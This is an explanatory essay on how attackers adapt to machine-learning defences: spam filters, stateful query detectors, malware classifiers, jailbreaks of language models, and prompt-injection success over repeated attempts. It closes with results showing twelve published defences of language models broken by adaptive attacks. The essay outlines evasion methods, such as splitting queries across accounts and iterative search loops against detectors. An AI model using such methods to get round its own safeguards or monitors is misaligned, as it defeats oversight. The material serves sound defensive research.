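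A fixed delay slows learning without preventing it. Suppose labels arrive 99 messages late. The defender can run 100 copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy handles every hundredth message and receives the label for one message before it handles the next. Over 10,000 messages, each copy handles 100 and has an expected regret of at most about 15.17. The total expected regret is therefore at most about 1,517, ten times the bound without delay. During the delay, the spammer can keep using whatever has just worked.

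Missing labels are manageable if the messages to label are chosen at random. If a person checks a random 1% of the mail and the algorithm counts each mistake found as 100, the resulting estimates are right on average but noisy. For 10,000 messages, the bound on expected regret against an oblivious adversary rises from 152 to about 3,000.

Usually, though, which labels are missing depends on the filter and the attacker. Users report spam that reaches their inbox, but few look through the spam folder for legitimate mail, so the defender gets little evidence when the filter blocks too much. He can correct this by letting a random sample of blocked messages through. He has no such remedy for an attack that works by staying unnoticed, such as a malicious program that the classifier passes and nobody ever identifies. His records are the same as if the program had been harmless, so any algorithm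 would behave identically in the two cases, and in one of them it would err every time the program appears, however many rounds go by.

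## Whether an attacker breaks independence as well as identical distribution

A spammer who finds a message that gets past the filter can keep sending it. Goodfellow (2019) argues in *A Research Agenda* that research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) has mostly ignored this possibility. Most of it lets the attacker violate the assumption that inputs are identically distributed, but still assumes they are independent.

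The usual measure of robustness has this limitation built in. A tester draws examples at random and looks for the most damaging change to each one within some limit, such as adding up to five words to a spam message. He then reports the share of examples for which he found a change that works:

E [ max over η in S of ℓ(x changed by η, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Here S is the set of allowed changes, and ℓ is 1 if the model errs and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum means that the attacker picks the most damaging allowed change, but the expectation assumes that his starting point is drawn at random. If the tester can disguise 30% of the spam messages, then a spammer who has to send one advertisement picked at random has a 30% chance of getting through. A spammer who can choose from many advertisements will send one of the 30% and always get through.

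Whether an attacker can choose in this way depends on the application. Goodfellow describes an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition system at a guarded entrance. Any failed attempt may get him arrested, so the average success rate matters a lot. But if he can buy a copy of the system, he can find out at home which accomplice and glasses will work. An attacker facing a detector of faked images can upload one candidate after another from anonymous accounts. Many images might serve his political purpose, and he needs only one to pass. A detector that catches 99% of randomly chosen fakes could therefore be of little use.

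### The test-set attack

In the simplest attack of this kind, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified examples until the model gets one wrong, then submits that one repeatedly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call the search for a misclassified example the "test set attack" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

If the model's error rate is r, an attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. Goodfellow gives the example of a classifier with a 2% error rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker with 10,000 queries needs about 50 to find a mistake, then repeats it in the remaining 9,950. Including the first mistake, the error rate over all 10,000 queries is 99.51%.

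For m queries, Goodfellow gives the formula (m − 1/r)/m, which leaves out the first mistake and so comes to 99.50% here. He also uses it to calculate that r would have to be roughly 0.0001 to hold this attacker to an error rate of 5%. He thinks that for many tasks even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes than that, in which case no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure.

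The formula is too optimistic when r is small, because it treats every search as if it took the average time. In fact some attackers are lucky early and gain a lot, while those who find nothing in m queries can't do worse than zero. Goodfellow does not derive the exact rate, but it takes only a few lines. Query t produces a mistake if the attacker has found one by then, which has probability 1 − (1−r)^t. Averaging over all m queries gives

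(1/m) Σ [1 − (1−r)^t] = 1 − (1−r)(1 − (1−r)^m) / (rm).

For 10,000 queries, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Error rate r on ordinary data | Goodfellow's formula | Exact expected rate | Attackers who find a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.50% | 99.51% | practically all |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% | practically all |
| 0.01% | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.001% | below zero | 4.8% | 9.5% |

So with an r of 0.0001, the attacker would reach about 37%, not 5%. To hold him to 5%, the defender would need an r of about 0.00001, a tenth of Goodfellow's figure. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would require the classifier to get about 300,000 independent test examples right without a mistake.

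Outcomes also vary widely around the average. At an r of 0.00001, nine attackers in ten find nothing, and the tenth gets about half of his messages through. When rm is well below 1, the expected rate is close to rm/2, so it doubles if the attacker has twice as many queries. To judge whether a classifier will withstand this attack, a defender has to know both its error rate and how many queries an attacker can make before someone notices him or replaces the model.

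### What dependence contributes

The test-set attack breaks independence, because once a message has got through, the next one is certain to be a copy of it. But dependence alone would not raise the expected error rate. Suppose a spammer picks one message at random from P and sends it 10,000 times without checking whether it arrives. The messages are completely dependent, but each one, taken by itself, is a random draw from P and has a 2% chance of getting past the filter. Expected values add up whether or not the events are independent, so the expected number of mistakes is still 200. Only the spread changes, with a 98% chance of no mistakes and a 2% chance of 10,000.

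The rise from 2% to 99.51% must therefore come from a change in the distribution of the individual messages. After the search, the spammer no longer draws from P. He uses the filter's earlier outputs to choose a message from the small part of P that this filter gets wrong. Choosing inputs this way raises the expected error and breaks both independence and identical distribution.

A supporter of the second view could correctly call this concept drift, but the usual robustness measure, which covers only limited changes to randomly drawn examples, would still miss it. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples altered to fool it, improves the model's score on that measure. According to Goodfellow, it generally does not reduce the error rate on unaltered data and often increases it, which makes the test-set attack slightly easier.

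### Models that change after each query

Goodfellow considers how several kinds of model would perform against an attacker who sees only their outputs, and concludes that a model has to keep changing after deployment.

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who finds one error can keep resubmitting it, and the model's error rate under attack approaches 100% as the number of queries grows.

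A randomised model draws its answer from fixed probabilities, so an input that causes a mistake once may not do so again. The attacker therefore has to estimate how often each input causes a mistake and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But if the most probable answer to even one input is wrong, the attacker can repeat that input and make the model err more than half the time. The multiplicative-weights algorithm resists this better because it updates its probabilities, provided that the defender learns the correct label and at least one of the defender's filters blocks the message.

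A model may also abstain from classifying inputs it is unsure about. This lowers r, but as long as some mistakes remain, the attacker only has to search longer.

The last kind of model memorises every input it receives and abstains when an input is repeated. An attacker can therefore exploit each mistake only once, and the error rate under attack is at most r. Unlike the online learning algorithms, this defence needs no labels. A spam filter that blocked every message on which it abstained would deliver a newsletter only to its first recipient. Goodfellow offers the method as proof that a changing model can resist an attack that defeats every fixed model, and does not recommend it for real use.

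Memorisation fails against an attacker with full access. He can run his own copy of the model until he has found 10,000 different mistakes, then submit each one once. Because he never repeats a mistake, the error rate is 100% from the first query. With an r of 2%, he would have to try about 500,000 examples on his own computer, which is a modest amount of work for most classifiers. Goodfellow hopes that future models will change so unpredictably that a stolen copy soon goes out of date. He concedes that training updates often ruin a model, and that nobody can yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing reliable models. Updates that use data from the attacker also expose the model to poisoning.

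The analysis so far assumes the attacker will accept any mistake. Causing a particular wrong label is harder. As a rough estimate, Goodfellow divides r by the number of classes. With ten classes, an r of 2% becomes 0.2%, and the search takes about 500 attempts instead of 50. Over 10,000 queries, the exact formula still gives an error rate of 95%. He thinks this attack would not be very effective in speech recognition, where the output can be any sentence.

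### Reducing errors overall

Gilmer and colleagues described the same attack a year earlier and drew a different conclusion. Every defence they surveyed had a nonzero error rate on unaltered test data, so an attacker could defeat it by submitting test examples. Many of the defences had raised that error rate, which made them more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model. They argue that unless the defender knows a lot about the attacker, a classifier that errs on more of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. They recommend reducing errors on ordinary data and on images with various kinds of noise.

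They also show how little protection a narrow defence can give. The best defence for handwritten digits at the time had survived many attacks that changed each pixel slightly. When they instead added an obvious mark that left the digit readable, they found an error after a median of six queries.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a section of the paper. He considers the size of the region where a model errs mostly irrelevant to security. It matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. For most undefended models, a standard one-step change to an image is very likely to cause an error, even though the changed images make up a vanishingly small part of the input space.

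The exact formula shows that each side is right for a different number of queries. With 10,000 queries, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% reduces the attacker's expected success only from 99.5% to 99.0%. With ten queries, expected success falls from 10.4% to 5.3%. Reducing errors therefore lowers the attacker's success roughly in proportion when he has few attempts, as at the guarded entrance, but hardly at all when he has many. Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar earlier result for attackers with more power. On an artificial dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that erred on fewer than one in 100 million random examples.

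Reducing errors therefore works best together with a limit on queries, which Goodfellow also suggests. The test-set attack needs far more queries than most honest users do. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) compares this to logging in to an account, where no sensible system would let a stranger guess passwords indefinitely.

### Defences that track queries

A memorising model could reject near-copies as well as exact ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a defence of this type in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. It addresses a more refined search than the test-set attack. The attacker starts from one image and changes it in many small steps, checking the model's answer each time, which produces long runs of similar queries.

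The system keeps each user's recent queries and measures the distance from each new query to the 50 most similar among them. It computes the distances with a neural network trained to ignore small rotations, shifts and changes in brightness. If the average distance falls below a threshold, the system flags the query, and the operator may close the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the images in the training set if a user submitted them in random order.

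The researchers ran two standard attacks on CIFAR-10 and let them continue after every alarm. Both always succeeded in the end. One needed an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, and the other needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest the defence can react, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. To get through that many alarms, the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts. When the researchers disguised the queries to look less alike, one of the attacks still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

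Later attackers did much better. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four defences, including the one from 2019. The strongest, Blacklight, rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones from any user, so opening new accounts doesn't help. It stopped all six standard attacks on three image datasets. Feng and colleagues then adapted the attacks to learn from the rejections what the defence counts as similar. Against Blacklight and the two other defences that reject queries, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on every dataset. They estimated that the additional queries would cost $1 to $18 at the prices of online services.

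The 2019 defence closes accounts instead of rejecting queries, so Feng and colleagues spread the standard attacks over several accounts. They needed fewer than 25 accounts for each attack, and two or three for the quickest ones, in which any wrong label counted as success.

A defender could respond by also flagging queries that are less alike, but honest users send similar queries too, such as successive stills from a security camera (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026). Even the 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean 1,000 wrongly flagged queries a day for a service that receives a million. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these defences can detect at a given false-alarm rate. *Query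 Provenance Analysis* (2024) tries to improve the trade-off by judging the history of queries as a whole instead of comparing them in pairs. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) observes that measuring this trade-off reliably requires an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that their method cannot detect an attacker who develops his inputs on a substitute model and submits only the finished result. The search phase of the test-set attack would also escape detection, because a series of unrelated messages looks like normal use. The method would detect the attacker only when he began repeating a message, and a spammer's repeated messages look much like a company's newsletter.

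### Success after many attempts

The number of attempts matters just as much for language models that act as agents, reading web pages, emails or files and carrying out tasks for a user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material in the hope that the model will follow them. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

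1 − (1 − p)^k.

A success rate of 1% looks low, but over 100 attempts this formula gives a 63% chance that at least one works.

Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, and the published figures rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Anthropic's model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat took its figures from the February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for the next version, Opus 4.6, which was operating a graphical user interface without additional safeguards. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for a single attempt.

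| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success | If attempts were independent and equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The table shows that one can't calculate the result of 100 attempts from the result of a single attempt. It does not rank the models, because the tests differ.

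The gap probably arises because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose that 37% of the goals in the Opus 4.5 test were out of reach, and that each attempt at the remaining 63% had a 7.5% chance of success. The expected rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly the reported values. Other mixtures would fit these three numbers equally well, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the goals were safe. But whenever goals vary in difficulty, the hard ones make up a growing share of those not yet achieved, so further attempts add less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts has the opposite effect, and the two effects can't be separated using the published rates.

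Results also depend heavily on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1% with safeguards on. Newer models do better. On the Gray Swan test that Schneier cites, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

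Few developers publish such figures. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reported attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, which is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who can try again. Google had published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3.

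A success rate can also be hard to interpret when the attacker had many attempts. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and reports that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If each environment received 100 attacks, the successes could all have occurred in 1.4% of the environments, or every environment could have had at least one. The first case would be reassuring for most users, but in the second a persistent attacker would succeed in every environment.

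Even a long series of failed attacks doesn't prove that a system is secure. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, this would show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 0.05% per attempt. But at that rate, another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The next attacker may also be more skilled than any participant, so Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

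These rates cover only the search for an attack that works. Once an attacker has found a text that hijacks an agent, he can put it on as many web pages as he likes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the text may work only some of the time, as with Goodfellow's randomised model. The total damage depends on how often the text works and how long the developer takes to block it.

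## Whether attackers in practice react to the model, and how fast

Deployed classifiers get worse over time. Some of the decline happens because attackers respond to the classifier, and some would have happened anyway. The first two views disagree partly about how much attackers contribute. The larger their share, the more a defender loses by retraining on recent data and ignoring the cause.

### Telling a reaction from natural change

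A spam filter can work well after each update and then get worse either because spammers react to it or because mail changes for other reasons, so this pattern alone doesn't show that spammers are reacting. A filter trained on January's mail is out of date by June even if no spammer has ever tested it, and retraining in June brings it up to date again.

Timing is more informative if the defender keeps scoring mail with the old filter after replacing it, without acting on the scores. Suppose the old filter missed 5% of spam in January and 20% in June, when the new one replaced it. If the mail is changing for reasons unrelated to the filter, the old filter's miss rate should keep rising in July. If spammers were writing their messages to get past the old filter, they no longer have a reason to, so its miss rate should level off or fall while the new filter's rises. In the threshold example,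 the spammers dropped their disguise as soon as it stopped working, so a retired threshold of 0.5 would have caught all their messages again. The defender should also set the date of the update in advance, because if he updates during a wave of attacks, the mail may change afterwards only because the wave was ending.

A second test is whether only the malicious class has changed. Sethi and Kantardzic count this as one sign of adversarial drift, but it would also happen if spammers changed what they sell.

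The third test compares different filters running at the same time. Suppose the spam sent to provider A's customers tends to get past A's filter but not B's, while the spam sent to B's customers tends to get past B's filter but not A's. A change in what spammers sell cannot easily explain this, since both providers are observed over the same period. Their customers may attract different spam, though, so it would be better for one provider to run both filters and assign accounts to them at random. This version works only if spammers can find out which accounts have which filter. Otherwise, they would write spam to get past the mixture of the two.

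### Spam

Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, found both kinds of change in spam. He tested whether particular words were unusually frequent in each week of a 2002 spam archive. Words from a scam about Nigerian bank accounts, such as "lagos" and "beneficiary", surged in week 18, and "christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" arrived in large numbers and soon stopped.

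The amount of spam also varied. By combining the archive with his own legitimate mail, Fawcett estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from 67% to 99%. One worldwide surge in 2002 came from many unprotected mail servers that had gone online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China. Filters did not cause these changes, but any of the changes could have made a filter less accurate.

Fawcett's evidence that spammers react to filters comes from the messages themselves. When filters began to look for words such as "viagra", spammers put punctuation inside the words or split them with HTML comments. Mail programs don't display these comments, so their only use is to evade filters, which shows that spammers added them in response to filtering. Fawcett doesn't date these steps, so his examples don't show how fast spammers reacted. They also show a reaction to filters in general rather than to a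 particular one, since a spammer who splits "viagra" may be guessing that most filters look for it.

People disagreed about whether spammers wrote for particular filters. In 2003, a participant in a mailing list for network operators thought it highly unlikely that spammers would tailor messages to each internet provider, since they could send 100 million messages and would hardly care whether 10 million or 10.05 million arrived. Juha (2003) replied that spammers did use different methods for AOL and Hotmail. This is only one person's testimony, but the two claims are compatible. Tailoring takes roughly the same effort for any provider, so it could be worthwhile against one with millions of mailboxes but not against a small one.

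### Abuse on Facebook

Facebook was large enough to be worth an attacker's effort. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe the classifiers that protected the site, which made 25 billion checks a day in March 2011. They divide the contest with an attacker into four phases. In the first, the attack runs undetected. In the second, the defender has noticed the attack and is preparing a response. In the third, the response works and the attacker has not yet noticed. In the fourth, the attacker is changing the attack. The attacker benefits during the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the other two.

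In one example, phishers used hijacked accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines and links to pages that stole passwords. When Facebook filtered the text, the phishers inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images, and spread their messages over several channels. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports and the senders' network addresses, and the phishers moved to botnets and proxy networks, which made those addresses less informative. Each of the phishers' moves weakened the feature that the latest defence relied on. Ordinary drift might do this once by coincidence but is unlikely to do so repeatedly.

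Text filters stopped working well against senders who had a reason to get around them, but Stein and colleagues report that approximate text matching tends to work well against chain letters on the same site. The people who forward chain letters are not trying to evade anything. Chain letters were hardly a smaller problem, since they could grow to between 1% and 5% of all communication between users within minutes.

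Attacks could grow within hours. In one phishing campaign, the number of messages rose exponentially as the attacker took over more accounts, and the system detected it in the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues would therefore rather have a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

Their account gives the order of the attackers' moves but not the time between them, except that the last two phases can be short. It does show that the defender can influence this time. Facebook let a suspected phisher see his own messages while hiding them from everyone else, so a test message appeared to have arrived. It also favoured features that are hard for attackers to change, preferring network addresses to wording, for example.

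Facebook had part of what the third test requires. For some rules, it suppressed the response for a small group of affected users and compared them with the rest to measure how well a classifier was working. This comparison cannot show how attackers would behave without the classifier, because they have already adapted to its use on everyone else.

### Android malware

The decline is easier to measure in malware, where researchers have large collections of dated programs. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Researchers had commonly mixed apps from all years and split them at random, so a classifier could train on apps newer than those it was tested on. *TESSERACT* instead trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps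 from 2015 and 2016. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a classifier misses malware or flags harmless apps. The scores in the last two rows are averages over the 24 test months.

| Training and testing | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from all years mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
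| The same, retrained monthly with labels for the 1% of apps it was least sure about | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| The same, retrained monthly with labels for all apps | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The people who wrote this malware were not responding to the models in the table. MaMaDroid's developers published it in 2017, after the newest app in the collection had appeared. The DREBIN paper dates from 2014, but Pendlebury and colleagues trained their own version of the classifier later, for the experiment. In the second row, the classifier was trained on apps from a later period than the ones it was tested on, so nobody who wrote the test apps could have been reacting to it. A classifier can therefore lose more than half of its score without anyone reacting to it.

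This is the best evidence for the second view, but it does not prove that the change was natural. Malware authors try to evade commercial antivirus products, and a change that hides an app from those may also hide it from DREBIN. A time-ordered test can't show whether the decay over time comes from this evasion or from new kinds of malware with new purposes.

Looking at the two classes separately doesn't show whether attackers reacted either, because the balance between missed malware and false alarms also depends on the training data. DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps in the two test years, more than half of the total, and wrongly flagged only 965 of roughly 65,000 harmless ones. MaMaDroid missed about four fifths of the malware and flagged even fewer harmless apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, instead of nine harmless apps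 for every malicious one, it missed 1,793 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,728 harmless ones in the same test set. So the original pattern, which looks as if only the malware had changed, partly reflects the mix of apps used for training.

The labels make it harder to see whether attackers reacted. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three engines, about 13% of the source collection. Malware that only a few engines detected would therefore be missing from the data, and malware that evaded all of them would be labelled harmless. Antivirus verdicts tend to settle after about a year, so the engines had probably come to detect many such apps by the time the researchers collected the labels. Still, the malware that best evaded detection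 is the most likely to be missing or mislabelled.

Monthly retraining on every app recovered about 70% of the lost score for both classifiers. This is encouraging for a defender who treats attacks as drift, but the malware in the experiment could not change in response to the retrained models. The recovery might be smaller against attackers who test their apps against each retrained model before release.

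### Safeguards of language models

The attacker of a language model is often its user. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of such requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

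AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert looking for help with biological misuse needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the first system. The second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. AISI attributes such gains to additional layers of safeguards and to finding and fixing jailbreaks faster. It saw little relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack.

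The 40-fold difference does not apply to the whole field. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even a well-defended model can be much weaker outside the area its developers worry about most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

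These times come from experts who set out to defeat each system, so they suggest how fast a skilled and determined attacker could react, but not how many ordinary users react to safeguards. In the field, the time between a fix and the next attack also includes the time an attacker takes to notice the fix and pass on the new method, which these tests leave out.

Even so, seven hours is short compared with most retraining schedules. Suppose a developer takes seven days to discover and fix each jailbreak, and attackers take one working day to find the next. A working jailbreak would exist seven days out of eight, or 88% of the time. Halving the developer's time to three and a half days would reduce that only to 78%, but if attackers instead needed a week to find each jailbreak, it would fall to 50%. If a model's weights are public, the developer cannot fix the copies that others run.

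In AISI's comparison, a published method was enough to attack the first system, and the expert had to learn little about the system itself, but he had to develop a new method for the second. Stronger safeguards may therefore increase the share of attacks that respond to a particular model, because generic attacks stop working.

### Attackers who guess

Much of the research assumes a white-box attacker, who uses the model's gradients to find the change to an input that raises the model's error fastest. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that such attackers are rare outside the laboratory. In the few recorded incidents, people mostly broke machine-learning systems by guessing or following a crude rule of thumb. The paper cites the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who asked why his company should prioritize adversarial examples when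 its detectors already missed many attacks that were more common.

They also obtained data from a company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. In presenting the work, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) reported that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. They examined a few of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

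Such a sample could easily miss sophisticated attacks, because it would not include pages that the detector confidently accepted. We also cannot tell from a page's novelty whether its author was trying to evade the detector or had simply made a new page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their paper's title.

An evasion contest in 2021 gives a better idea of what people can do without gradients. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Lowd and Meek's algorithm needed tens of thousands of queries against a spam filter. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contest result fits Lowd and Meek's expectation that domain knowledge would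 save many queries. The number of queries is a poor guide to how long an attack takes, since the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winning team submitted last.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further than Apruzzese and colleagues, arguing that most real applications may have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can rarely see a model's gradients or query it. The most practical attacks there are simple changes that an attacker makes without knowing or querying the model.

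This evidence counts against the assumption that attackers know the model and respond optimally. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a better defence, because attackers have no reason to switch to a new trick while an old one works. The phishers on Facebook, for example, started using botnets only after simpler methods had stopped working.

### How guessing can depend on the model

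Even when attackers use simple methods, the data can depend on the model if the attackers or their income respond to the results. Suppose spammers use two disguises, A and B, each in half of their messages, and the filter passes 1% of messages with A and 10% of those with B. The spammers don't investigate why B gets through more often, but each week they divide their messages between the disguises in proportion to last week's sales, which are proportional to the number of messages delivered. B's share rises from 50% to 91% after one week and 99% after two. The share of spam that gets through rises from 5.5% to 9.2% and then 9.9%. If the filter had passed 10% of A and 1% of B, A's share would have risen instead.

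In general, if q_t(i) is the share of messages with disguise i in week t and a_f(i) is the share of those that filter f passes, then

q_{t+1}(i) = q_t(i) · a_f(i) / Σⱼ q_t(j) · a_f(j).

The filter appears in the formula, so the distribution of next week's mail depends on the filter. The rule has the same form as the multiplicative-weights algorithm, with disguises in place of filters. The rule doesn't require individual spammers to learn. If each spammer used one disguise forever, and those who earned more sent more while those who earned nothing gave up, the shares would change the same way.

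The distribution stays independent of the filter only if an attacker's results don't affect what he sends next. The blind changes to network traffic meet this condition the first time someone tries them, but not once attackers start repeating the ones that worked.

The same formula shows when a defender can ignore the dependence. Each week, the odds of B against A are multiplied by the ratio of their pass rates. With a ratio of 10, B reaches odds of ten to one within a week. If the filter passes 11% of B and 10% of A, the ratio is 1.1 and the same shift takes about 24 weeks. A defender who retrains every month would then see mostly natural change, and the second view would work well for him. If his filter had one large gap, such as a disguise that it nearly always passes, spammers would react strongly within days, even if they knew nothing about gradients.

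## How far fixed test sets overstate robustness

Developers who test a defence before release usually use a static attack, a set of attack texts or altered images made before the defence. An adaptive attack is built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker may be restricted only by the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about the attacker's access and goals.

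Researchers have scored many defences against both static and adaptive attacks and found gaps of up to 98 percentage points. If static attacks fail because they are old and familiar, a defender can close the gap by collecting newer ones, as with any other drift. But if adaptive attacks succeed because they respond to the particular defence, no set of attacks collected beforehand will predict how often they succeed. Another possible explanation is that the adaptive attackers tried harder.

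### Broken defences of image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published defences of image classifiers and broke 30 of them, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients. Such defences make the gradients useless to a white-box attacker, for example by rounding the input, but do not remove the classifier's errors. An attacker who replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation can find the errors again.

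By 2020, developers knew to test their defences against adaptive attacks, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless circumvented thirteen defences whose developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be tuned to the defence. A developer who runs a standard attack with full access to the model may therefore still greatly overestimate its robustness.

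How the results of several attacks are combined can also hide a weakness. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 50 of 100 images. If they succeed on different images, an attacker who picks the better attack for each image succeeds on all 100, but reporting only the best single attack gives a success rate of 50%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the per-image success rate, which here is 100%. They also compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, because a developer who changes the defence after seeing the result needs a new attack that takes the change into account.

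Two approaches have held up, with limits. Adversarial training still resists adaptive attacks, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of attack not used in training. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, has a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result. That size is typically smaller than the smallest change a person would notice.

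### Twelve defences of language models

When researchers turned to language models, most went back to static tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that developers were testing defences on fixed collections of known jailbreaks and prompt injections, or with general-purpose attack programs that used limited computing power. They re-tested 12 defences, and for most of these the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates.

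The researchers used four families of attack. All four repeat the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. Gradient methods calculate which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when it makes progress. The search method uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family uses human attackers. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

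| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
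| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out simulated office tasks, such as handling email, while some of the data they read contain injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues measured static attack success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on the same benchmark.

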